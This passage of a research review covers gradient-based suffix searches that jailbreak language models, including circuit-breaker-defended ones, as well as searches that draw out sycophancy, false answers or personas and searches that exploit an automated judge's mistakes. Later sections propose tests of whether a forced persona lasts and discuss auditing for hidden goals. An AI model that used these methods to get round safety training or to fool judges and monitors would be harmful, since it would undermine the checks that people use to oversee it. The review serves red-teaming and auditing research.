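| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breaking, which trains a model to produce incoherent text instead of harmful content. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the search started from replies that had worked on the undefended model, but this figure covers only the requests that had such a reply.

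A better fixed string can achieve much of the same gain. With openings chosen by AdvPrefix, the method from Zhu and colleagues, ordinary GCG succeeded on 70% of requests on Llama 3, almost as many as with sampled replies, but on only 14% on the defended model. Combining AdvPrefix openings with sampled replies raised success to 81% on Llama 3 and 48% on the defended model. Sampling replies therefore helped most on the defended model.

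Adding a random sample to the agreeing opening made almost no difference on Llama 3. Adding the best successful reply found so far raised the rate to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%. In another test, a search that picked its swaps at random but used the new objective to choose among them did much better than ordinary GCG. The objective therefore seems to matter most when the program chooses which suffix to keep. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly picks a new target from sampled replies, and reports better results than REINFORCE for the same amount of computation.

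A step with sampled replies took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1.3 seconds for an ordinary GCG step. To save time, Geisler and colleagues cut replies off at 128 tokens during the search and scored up to 512 tokens afterwards. With the longer replies, the success rate rose from 66% to 73% on Llama 3 but fell from 63% to 56% on Llama 2.

A character could easily fade after 128 tokens, and the objective covers only one turn. In principle, the program could also sample the model's answers to later questions. Dinh Ho and colleagues made forced answers more durable by adding a second turn to a fixed-string loss. With sampled replies, however, each extra turn would make every step require more computation.

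### When the search fools the judge

The GCG version used the same judge to guide the search and measure the results, so we can't tell from its success rates whether the suffixes exploited that judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues also combined their objective with projected gradient descent (PGD), using one judge during the search and another for evaluation.

With the fixed string, the search judge's success rates for 128-token replies averaged 3 points higher than the other judge's across the five models. With sampled replies, the gap averaged about 13 points, and on Gemma 1.1 2B the search judge's rate was 96% while the other judge's was 70%. Part of the apparent gain from sampled replies therefore came from satisfying one particular judge. Some of it was real, because the other judge still rated sampled replies higher than the fixed string on all five models when it read 512 tokens.

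*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, drawn from several kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). Other judges also did poorly on these replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, one judge scored 0.64 at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for GCG with sampled replies, where 0.5 is chance.

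People also didn't rate replies from later in the searches as more harmful. However, the researchers had labeled only replies that the first judge flagged, which removed the obvious refusals. The remaining cases are therefore unusually hard to judge, and this filtering may also explain why harmfulness didn't seem to rise.

A search that can produce any text can make a judge score gibberish above real answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), researchers trained a program to do this to a reward model, an automated scorer of answers. The gibberish's average score rose from −18 to 44, compared with 17 for answers from GPT-5. A suffix search has less freedom, because the judge receives only the target model's response.

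A search for a persona could score outputs with a personality classifier, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used in P4. Any neurotic opinion would then count as a success, so the model wouldn't have to reproduce GPT-4's wording. But if the classifier responds to the word "neurotic", the search could succeed by making the model repeat that word.

### Searching along a persona direction

An objective based on activations doesn't need a judge during the search. Saini and colleagues, who also tested GCG on the three unwanted tendencies discussed above, developed two such methods, RESGA and SAEGA. For each tendency, they computed a direction, v, by comparing a model's average activations on examples with and without the tendency, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

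RESGA searches for a prompt that turns the activations away from v. If e(t) is the activation at the last token when the input includes prompt t, its score is:

f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / (length of e(t))

The score is highest when the activation points directly away from v. RESGA combines this score with EPO's readability penalty and search procedure, and searches for eight-token prompts. It tests candidates on changing batches of questions, so a prompt has to work on more than one.

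SAEGA uses the same score but builds v with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. SAEGA picks the 20 features whose activity differs most between the two sets of examples and combines their directions into v.

The table shows how often each model preferred the unwanted answer. In the "Steering vector" column, the researchers changed the activations directly. In the next column, GPT-4o repeatedly criticized and rewrote a prompt.

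| Tendency | Model | GCG | Steering vector | GPT-4o rewriting | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 79.0% | 56.1% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 58.7% | 80.0% | 71.5% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| False answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 50.7% | 48.2% | 45.1% | 47.0% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.1% | 37.0% | 47.0% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
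| | Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 57.3% | 38.4% | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Short-term rewards | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.0% | 47.5% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 40.5% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 47.5% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Average | | 53.6% | 56.1% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

RESGA and SAEGA did clearly better than GCG on average, though GCG was best at reducing agreement on Gemma. They beat GPT-4o's rewriting by less than two points, so much of the benefit was available without access to the model's activations.

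The direction carried information about the tendencies. When Saini and colleagues replaced v with a random direction, the models agreed with the user in 74% to 85% of cases, about as often as with no added prompt. The gradient also helped, since random token swaps gave rates of 68% to 76%.

It's less clear what the direction measured. The token priming described earlier, in which a "b" in the prompt favored "(B)" over the unwanted "(A)", came mostly from RESGA. Saini and colleagues attribute it to attention heads that copy earlier tokens. But RESGA's score depends only on the activations, not on the answer labels. The label probably entered the score through the direction, because in these examples a model about to agree is often also about to answer "(A)".

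The same shortcut may have affected the test on short-term rewards. The paper gives one example prompt from each method for Llama on that test, and both contain a capital "B". SAEGA's lowest rate in the table, 31.5%, is for the same test and model.

Other results look more like a real change in how the model answers. SAEGA's prompts for reducing agreement made "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. One search started from a readable sentence about correcting misconceptions respectfully, kept most of it, and reduced the unwanted answers from 71.2% to 51.7%. But all these rates come from comparing the probabilities of candidate answers, so they don't show how the models would answer freely.

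### Matching the effect of a steering vector

Akar used a steering vector differently. His method, ActGCG, looks for a suffix that has the same effect on the model as adding the vector would. It works in two stages:

1. Run the prompt without a suffix, add the steering vector at the chat template's tokens between the user's message and the reply, and record the resulting activations in four layers.
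2. Use GCG's search to find a 20-token suffix that produces similar activations at the same tokens.

The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

loss = Σ (length of [activation with the suffix − recorded activation])²

The sum runs over the four layers and the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues had found that suffixes act mostly through these tokens.

A small example shows why matching the activations differs from following a direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Without a suffix it is (3, 1), and adding the steering vector (0, 2) gives a target of (3, 3). Two suffixes produce the following activations.

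| Activation with the suffix | Squared distance from the target | Score along the vector |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 1.1 |
| (0, 4) | 10 | 2.0 |

The last column uses RESGA's formula without the minus sign, so a higher score means that the activation points more closely along the vector. (0, 4) scores higher, but setting the first number to 0 might remove information about the user's question. ActGCG ranks (3, 2) higher because its objective also includes preserving the parts of the activation that the vector doesn't change.

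Akar compared ActGCG with an earlier method, SSR, which controls only the angle between the activation and the vector. On Gemma-2-2B, with both methods reading the same tokens, ActGCG produced German replies for 86.7% of prompts and SSR for 53.3%.

### German and refusal

Akar tested two vectors, one that makes a model answer in German and one that stops it from refusing harmful requests. The table shows the results on Gemma-2-2B, with a separate suffix for each of 30 ordinary prompts and 22 harmful requests.

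| Measure | Steering vector | ActGCG suffix | Fixed-string suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in German | 90.0% | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Replies with no refusal phrase | 81.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Harmful replies, according to HarmBench's judge | 50.0% | 27.3% | 13.6% |

For German, the suffixes succeeded on 26 prompts and the vector on 27. On three other models, the suffixes succeeded on 97% to 100% of prompts. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Akar chose the vector's strength by comparing results on the same prompts. At half the strength, the success rate on Gemma was 53.3%.

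A single suffix could also work for many prompts, including ones it wasn't optimized on. Akar optimized one suffix per model on 20 prompts and tested it on 30 new ones. The suffixes produced German replies to 73.3% of the new prompts on Gemma-2-2B, 80.0% on Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% on Llama-3.2-3B.

For refusal, ActGCG's suffixes reproduced only part of the vector's effect. They removed refusal phrases at least as well as the vector did, but led to harmful answers only about half as often. On Qwen3-1.7B, they led to harmful answers to 9 of the 22 requests, compared with 11 for fixed-string suffixes. Doubling the number of search steps raised ActGCG's count to 12.

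The losses for German and refusal were similar, so a close match in activations didn't guarantee the behavior. Akar suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with complying. The vector's own results support this, since it removed refusal phrases from 81.8% of replies but produced harmful answers in only 50.0%.

Matching the target activations more closely can make the result worse. Free vectors can match them more closely than text, but on Qwen3-1.7B they produced German replies for only 70.0% of prompts, compared with 96.7% for text suffixes. Many of the other replies were empty. Akar suspects that the steering vector was too strong, in which case the text suffixes may have done better because they matched it less exactly.

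He also turned the suffixes back into a steering vector. He averaged the changes that 30 German suffixes made to Gemma's activations, then added twice that average to its activations on prompts with no suffix. The model answered in German for 80.0% of the prompts. Vectors from single suffixes worked less well, at 63.3%, which suggests that the suffixes had a common effect mixed with changes specific to each one. However, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that there may be no single change to a model's activations that fully reproduces a prompt's effect.

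German is an easy test for a method like this, because almost every word of a reply shows whether it worked. A vector for a sailor persona would be harder to interpret. If a researcher built it by comparing a sailor's replies with an assistant's, it would also pick up the subject of the sea, so a suffix could match the vector just by making the assistant talk about ships.

### Success without the persona

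Each objective leaves a different way for a search to succeed without producing the intended character.

| What the search scores | How it can succeed without the persona | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed opening | The model retracts the opening, changes the subject or stops | Gemma 1.1 7B wrote the agreeing opening, then continued harmlessly |
| Sampled replies | The replies fool the judge | The search judge counted 96% of attacks on Gemma 1.1 2B as successes, and another judge 70% |
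| Activations | The direction measures something else | Prompts meant to reduce agreement contained the letter "b" |

A clear advantage of sampled replies is that a judge reading the whole reply can penalize a retraction, which the other two objectives do not detect. Activation objectives save the compute needed to generate replies during the search, but a researcher has to establish separately what the activation direction represents.

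Some evidence suggests that such directions can track personality. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model along several trait directions changed its scores on a personality questionnaire almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that scores along trait directions rose with the level of the trait requested in the system prompt. But both tests rely on a model's descriptions of itself or on its instructions, and neither measures what it does when a choice has consequences.

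In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B along directions for altruism and forgiveness while it played games involving money. In one game, the model had $100 and decided how much to give to another player. Steering toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to $55, so that direction affected behaviour as well as language.

In other games, the model's words changed more than its choices. When it had to compensate a player it had harmed, stronger steering toward altruism tripled the altruism ratings from the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, but raised the payment by only half. In a game about trusting a player who had betrayed it, steering toward forgiveness made the model's replies sound more forgiving, but it sent less money. It described payments of around $30 as a cautious way to rebuild confidence.

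A search that used this forgiveness direction could therefore find a suffix that made the model talk about forgiveness but act less forgivingly. Counting the dollars would reveal the problem, but the same kind of judge would miss it, because the judge also responded to talk of forgiveness.

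## How would one test whether an elicited persona lasts?

To test whether an elicited persona lasts, one would ask the model unrelated questions and continue the conversation into later turns, including turns after deleting the suffix. No published study appears to have done both for a persona elicited by an optimized suffix. The nearest evidence comes from personas set up with ordinary prompts, and it suggests that a persona depends heavily on the user's latest message and the conversation before it.

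### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built a scale for how far a model has moved from its default character. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles that ranged from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, under five different system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). A judge model picked out the replies in which the model had fully taken on the role and didn't mention being an AI. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get one vector per role. They also had the models answer the same questions as themselves, and then subtracted:

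Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives the model's position along it. The researchers also found the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without using the default assistant. This direction was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Bards and ghosts lay toward one end, and evaluators, consultants and the default assistant lay toward the other.

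When a system prompt told Qwen to be a debugger, it took on the job but still gave its name as Qwen. Steering its activations along the axis, away from the assistant end, made it introduce itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time.

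Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

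This may overstate the role of the latest message. Messages in one conversation tend to share a subject, so the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones. A researcher would have to send the same message after different histories to separate its effect from that of the earlier messages.

One case study shows how easily a persona can be lost. The first message told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant end of the scale, while requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it was in the assistant's usual range. It had complied with every earlier harmful request, but it refused the next one in half of the attempts.

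A test of a forced persona has to use the same questions in every condition, because the questions also affect the persona. Whatever the suffix does, asking a model about a tax form will tend to pull it toward the assistant persona, and asking about its childhood will tend to pull it away.

### Does a long conversation weaken a persona or strengthen it?

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon, in the other half. The instruction to play the character stayed in the system prompt throughout.

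The researchers generated each 100-round conversation once, cut it off at ten points and asked each test question separately after each cut, so the answer to one question couldn't influence the next. Running a separate 100-round conversation for every question would have taken too many resources.

As the conversations went on, the models' knowledge of the character, style of speech and consistency all got worse, especially in conversations about ordinary tasks. Their scores on a personality interview moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no character assigned. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a character from replies without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models also drifted from their characters, but less. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so lost instructions can't explain the result.

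A persona can also begin to fade much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation grows.

In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a longer conversation history can also strengthen a change of personality. They gave a model one personality in the system prompt, then filled the user's messages with questionnaire items answered in the opposite way. On GPT-4o, the targeted trait moved further as they added more of these turns. Unrelated filler text had little effect, never producing more than about 7% of the largest possible shift across eight models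 and three questionnaires.

The two results are compatible if the content of the history matters more than its length. In the first study, much of the history was ordinary tasks, which suit the default assistant. In the second, every turn added evidence for the new personality. But content can't be the whole explanation, because the characters in *Persistent Personas?* also faded, though more slowly, in conversations that were only about the characters.

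The questionnaires probably exaggerated the second result. The examples in the history had the same form as the test items, so a model could score well by continuing a pattern of answers. Sandhan and colleagues also tested the method in tutoring, mental health and customer support scenarios, where it achieved at most about 30% of the possible shift, compared with often 70% or more on the questionnaires. A test of a forced persona should therefore rely mainly on tasks and open questions.

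They also tried an adversarial suffix of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced. It produced at most 5% of the possible shift on GPT-4o but 36% to 48% on MedGemma-27B, a medical model. The suffix was designed to override earlier instructions and had not been optimized for a personality, so some of the shift on MedGemma may mean only that the model stopped following its assigned personality and went back to its default.

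### When the prompt disappears but the conversation stays

A software fault provided the closest existing test of removing the text that set up a persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and carried out automated checks between conversations with its user. The software included Paul's description in the system prompt only on the first turn, though the whole conversation remained available on later turns. One day the agent answered a greeting as if Paul were somebody else.

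Fraile Navarro deliberately reproduced the fault. The persona never failed in 20 sessions when the description was present on every turn. When the description was absent, the result depended on the preceding exchange. The agent stayed Paul in all 20 sessions after a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, but it spoke of Paul as someone else in 8 of 10 sessions after a single automated check. Putting the description back restored the persona in all 10 sessions.

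The loss often didn't show in ordinary conversation. When the user contradicted the confused agent, it sometimes went back to chatting normally. The researcher then asked 18 of these apparently recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered primarily as Paul, whereas all 17 agents that had kept the description did. A tester who read only the ordinary conversation would have counted nearly all 18 as Paul.

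The study covers one model in one piece of software, and the automated check and the human conversation also differed in content. Removing the description left the software's own system prompt in place, and that prompt supported a competing identity. Even so, the results show that a conversation can sometimes keep a persona going by itself, which makes it harder to test whether a suffix has a lasting effect.

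### A test for a forced persona

The test proposed here combines parts of these studies. Much of its design comes from *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which had a different aim. Li, Shi and colleagues edited models' weights to make unwanted personas, such as a sycophantic one, hard to bring out, then checked whether the persona returned during a conversation.

For each persona, the test used 50 questions that had not been used in the editing, each followed by four more user messages. These messages were written in advance so that they could not be adapted to a model's answers, and each model's own replies stayed in the conversation. A judge scored the persona in every reply from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (it dominates the reply). The fifth turn's question also had a version that made sense without the earlier conversation, so that it could be asked in a new chat. However,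 the instruction to adopt the persona stayed in the system prompt for all five turns, so a test of a suffix needs an extra step that removes the suffix.

Suppose a search has found a suffix that makes a model open with "Ahoy, I am a sailor" when a user asks for the capital of France. The test would then run as follows:

1. Repeat the search from at least five random starting points, and keep every suffix that forces the opening.
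2. Before looking at any results, write 50 questions that have nothing to do with France or the sea, such as how to fill in a tax form or respond to a rude colleague.
3. Ask each question with the suffix attached, to see whether the persona carries over to other subjects.
4. Return to the original exchange about France, and ask each question as the next turn in its own copy of that conversation.
5. Repeat step 4 with the suffix deleted from the first message.
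6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 after several more scripted turns, some about ordinary tasks and some about the speaker.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used separate copies in the same way to study long coding sessions. The researchers copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and then discarded the copy, so the test questions never entered the original session.

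In step 5, the program must also run the shortened conversation from the beginning. Chat software often saves time by reusing the internal states it computed for earlier text, and *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) reports that such states can preserve the influence of an optimized input after the input is removed.

### What to measure

Testers should remove phrases like "I am a sailor" from each reply before the judge sees it, which the P4 study did not do. The judge should also score the quality of each reply separately. In a study by Li and colleagues, one comparison method seemed to remove most of an impolite persona, scoring 74 out of 100, but the judge could assess only 19 of the 250 replies because the edited model mostly wrote meaningless text. A suffix could also make replies incoherent, and incoherent replies can look unlike the assistant's without showing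 another persona.

One judge isn't enough. In a check by Ding and colleagues, five judges disagreed even on whether real coding sessions made a model sound less like an assistant, on average, than filler text did. Simple counts that need no judge, such as how often "as an AI" appears in replies, can show whether the judges are responding to something visible in the text.

Some questions should concern traits that the target string doesn't mention. A plain request to play a sailor might make the model blunter, more superstitious and more willing to take risks. If the suffix brings out the same character, it should move those traits in the same directions. A general shift wouldn't be enough to show this, because traits in language models tend to move together. When Sandhan and colleagues changed a model's extraversion, its openness changed too, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.43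 in people. The test should therefore include a request to play a different character, such as a farmer, and the suffix's effects should resemble the sailor's more than the farmer's.

The tester should ask the model directly who is speaking, using a separate copy of the conversation because the answer could influence everything after it. A model may claim to be a sailor but behave like an assistant, or the reverse, so this answer shouldn't replace the other 50.

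With access to the activations, a researcher can also measure the model's position on the Assistant Axis while it answers. Raw projections mean little by themselves, but two reference points turn them into a scale:

relative position = (default − measured) / (default − plain request)

Suppose the average projection is 20 for the default assistant, 8 after a plain request to play a sailor and 17 with the suffix. The relative position is (20 − 17) / (20 − 8), or 0.25, so the suffix has moved the model a quarter as far from its default as the request did. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only for measurement, with a random direction as a control.

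The axis measures distance from the assistant but doesn't identify the character. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful replies. A second direction, from the default assistant to the model playing a sailor on request, would help show whether the suffix had moved the model toward the sailor in particular. The readings should only supplement the scored replies, because position on the axis matches behavior only moderately well.

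### The controls

Each control offers a simpler explanation for a high score, and the suffix has to do better than that explanation predicts.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The questions with nothing added | The model shows these traits anyway |
| A random suffix of the same length | Any odd text would disturb the model in the same way |
| A plain request to play a sailor | The test is too hard for any persona to pass (this also shows what success looks like) |
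| The opening prefilled, without a suffix | The forced words alone produce the rest of the reply |
| The forced reply pasted into a fresh conversation, without the suffix | The model is only staying consistent with what it has apparently already written |

The first control matters most for self-descriptions. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) treated several chat models as therapy clients, and the models described their training in terms of injury and shame. Removing the conversation's history changed the frequency of these themes by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change and suggests that the themes had not built up over the conversation. Such themes would also appear in a suffix test, and without the first control a researcher might attribute them to the suffix.

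It's best to prefill the same opening with and without the suffix. Any difference between the replies must then come from the suffix's effect on the continuation.

The last control measures how much the transcript alone sustains a persona in later turns. A chat model has access to earlier turns only through the conversation's text and any states the software has saved. If the first reply says "Ahoy, I am a sailor", the model rereads those words before writing its second reply, and it may go on as a sailor simply because a sailor seems to be speaking. It would do the same if a person had typed that reply. The researcher therefore starts a new conversation, enters the question about France without the suffix, and inserts the forced reply as if the model had just written it. Any persona in the next answer comes from consistency with the transcript.

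If the persona is stronger when the suffix remains in the first message than when it is removed, the suffix is still affecting the later turn. If the persona scores the same either way, the suffix's influence ended with the reply it produced.

Deleting the suffix should give the same results as pasting the reply into a fresh conversation, because the model receives the same text either way. If the results differ by more than sampling noise, the software has probably kept some saved states. Once deleted, a suffix can leave behind only the text that the model wrote under its influence, not a hidden change of character.

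Models differ in how much a transcript influences what they do next, so each model needs its own control. *History Anchors* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw a record of three harmful decisions and had to choose the next one. Four leading models never chose a harmful action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one 76% of the time.

### An invented result

Suppose the test gives the following results for one suffix. Each number is how many of the 50 replies the judges considered in character after any explicit claim to be a sailor was removed. The second column is for questions with the addition in the same message. The other two columns are for the same questions asked one turn after the exchange about France.

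| Addition | Same message | Next turn, addition kept | Next turn, addition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Random suffix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimized suffix | 34 | 20 | 11 |
| Request to play a sailor | 48 | 45 | 30 |
| Prefilled opening, no suffix | 22 | n/a | 10 |
| Forced reply, pasted in | n/a | n/a | 11 |

The suffix carries over to new questions, bringing out the sailor in 34 replies, compared with one for random text. Prefilling the opening accounts for 22 of those 34, so the forced words explain much of the effect but not all. The suffix must also change how the model continues, unless the replies it produces open with other words that suit a sailor better.

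On the next turn, 20 of 50 replies are in character if the suffix stays in the conversation, compared with 11 if only the forced reply stays. Both conditions use the same 50 questions, so the test should count the questions whose result differs between them. Suppose 12 were in character only with the suffix and 3 only without it. If the suffix made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the suffix still affects the second turn, but a researcher should repeat the test with new questions before relying on it.

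After the suffix is deleted, 11 replies remain in character, compared with one for a random suffix. The pasted reply also gives 11, as expected, and a reply with a prefilled opening gives 10. The transcript therefore accounts for all of the remaining effect, and someone could have produced nearly all of it by typing the opening. A researcher without the last control might instead report that the persona had persisted without the suffix.

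After the plain request is removed, its replies keep the model in the sailor character in 30 cases, compared with 11 for the optimized suffix. This is presumably because the replies to the plain request contain much more of the character. A score close to 30 for the suffix would have been better evidence of a persona, because its reply would have conveyed the character about as well as one written on request. But it wouldn't show that the suffix had a lasting effect apart from that text.

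If the suffix instead scored 34, 11 and 11, that would mean it affects only the message it appears in. Scores of 22, 10 and 10 would match prefilling throughout, which would mean the search had only forced the opening. If the suffix scored 34 but the judges rated half of those replies incoherent, the researcher would need to check whether the replies sounded like a sailor or merely unlike an assistant.

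All these figures describe one suffix. Suppose five searches produced suffixes that scored 34, 31, 29, 3 and 2 in the first test. The average, about 20, isn't close to any of these scores. The 250 replies behind it also aren't independent, since each set of 50 shares a suffix. A more informative report would say that three of the five searches found something that carried over to new questions, and then compare those three on traits that the target never mentioned. If all three made the model blunter, more superstitious and more willing to take risks, they probably led to a similar character. If one made it blunt, another sentimental and the third fond of numbered lists, they would have little in common beyond the words that the search had forced.

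## What can an auditor conclude when a search succeeds or fails?

A successful search proves that at least one input makes the model produce the target. An auditor usually also wants to know how often ordinary users will see the behavior, or whether the model is disposed to act that way. A success is stronger evidence on these questions when the same search would rarely succeed on a model without the problem.

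Suppose an auditor suspects that a chat model has a hostile persona, and a search finds a suffix that makes the model begin a reply with "I despise you all". The auditor could then make any of three claims.

| Claim | For the hostile persona | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some input makes the model write the sentence | Find one such input |
| Frequency | Ordinary users often get hostile replies | Sample ordinary conversations |
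| Disposition | The model turns hostile under certain conditions, such as after an insult | Vary the conditions and see whether the hostility follows |

The frequency of a behavior is a sum over every possible input x:

frequency = Σ p(x) × p(behavior | x)

The overall rate of a behavior in ordinary use is the sum of p(x) × p(behavior | x) over all inputs x, where p(x) is the share of ordinary messages that consist of x. A search finds one input with a high p(behavior | x), but no ordinary user will ever type 20 unreadable tokens, so that input adds practically nothing to the sum. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains a certain readable phrase, and the phrase brings out hostility half the time. Those messages would add 5 in a million to the overall rate, or 50 hostile replies a day on a service that handles 10 million messages a day. An auditor who read 3,000 ordinary replies would have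 only about a 1.5% chance of seeing one.

Some researchers therefore search for likely prompts instead of any prompt that works. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes training a model to write each prompt x roughly in proportion to p(x) × p(behavior | x), which favors prompts that are both plausible and effective. The research lab Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out rare behaviors. According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab also calculates a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a description of the behavior.

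A model can have a disposition even if it rarely shows the behavior. The assistant that researchers fine-tuned on short stories, for example, gave harmful advice only when users turned rude, but it had the disposition even in conversations where it never gave such advice. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, describes preliminary experiments that vary one feature of a scenario at a time to find what a behavior depends on. *PropensityBench* draws a related distinction between what a model can do and what it would do if it had dangerous capabilities.

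### How much should one result change an auditor's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a harmful persona after a search succeeds:

p(persona | success) = p(success | persona) × p(persona) / p(success)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a harmful persona that is ready to appear. Also suppose a strong search forces a hostile opening on 99% of the models with the persona and 95% of those without it, so it succeeds on 99 models with the persona and 855 without. If an auditor picks a model at random and the search succeeds, the probability that the model has the persona rises only from 10% to 99/954, or about 10.4%.

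Now suppose the optimizer is weak and succeeds on 10% of the models with the persona and 5% of the others. It fails on 90 models with the persona and 855 without it. A failure lowers the probability that a model has the persona from 10% to 90/945, or 9.5%.

| Search | Result | Models with the persona | Models without it | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Success | 99 | 855 | 10.4% |
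| Strong | Failure | 1 | 45 | 2.2% |
| Weak | Success | 10 | 45 | 18.2% |
| Weak | Failure | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

The auditor would learn much more from a failure of the strong search or a success of the weak one, but each happens with only about one model in 20. A better test would succeed far more often on models with the persona than on those without it. If it succeeded on 60% of models with the persona and 3% of the others, a success would raise the probability that a model has the persona from 10% to 69%. Testing whether the persona lasts might come closer to this than testing whether the model can produce an opening.

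Nobody knows these rates for real personas. To estimate them, researchers would have to run the same search on models known to have the persona and models known to lack it. They have done part of this for hidden goals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent identified the hidden goal researchers had trained into a model only 13% of the time, even though it could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. It failed partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

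Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and such an agent never reports one in a model that has none. The probability that a model has a hidden goal falls only to 8.8% if a single agent finds nothing, and to 6.1% if the pooled investigation finds nothing.

### Short prompts and memorized text

Forcing a string can be informative if the search has to meet a condition that few models or strings would satisfy by chance. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used a length limit to test whether a model had memorized a text. They rejected the idea that a text is memorized whenever some prompt produces it, because the prompt could contain the whole text and an instruction to repeat it. They used this ratio instead:

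compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly

A text counted as memorized if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length was above 1. A prompt shorter than the text usually can't specify all of it, so the model has to supply the rest.

The MiniPrompt program uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. It starts with five random tokens. If GCG succeeds, the program tries again with one token fewer, and if GCG fails, it adds five tokens. The first attempt gets up to 200 steps, and the limit rises by 20% each time the prompt grows.

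Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four kinds of text on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Pythia-1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations and a smaller share of sentences from Wikipedia. The program never found a prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained.

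The news sentences are a more important control than the 100 random strings, which were almost certain to fail however good the search was. There are far fewer short prompts than long strings, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. News sentences are much more predictable, so a model might have been able to reconstruct some of them from short prompts. Since it didn't, a short prompt is decent evidence that the text was in the training data.

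A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a shorter prompt may exist that the search didn't find. A random search used in place of GCG found slightly longer prompts but gave the same overall pattern, so the result doesn't depend on GCG's use of gradients. The ratio of output length to prompt length can also be high without memorization, since a model can follow a short instruction to count from 1 to 1,000.

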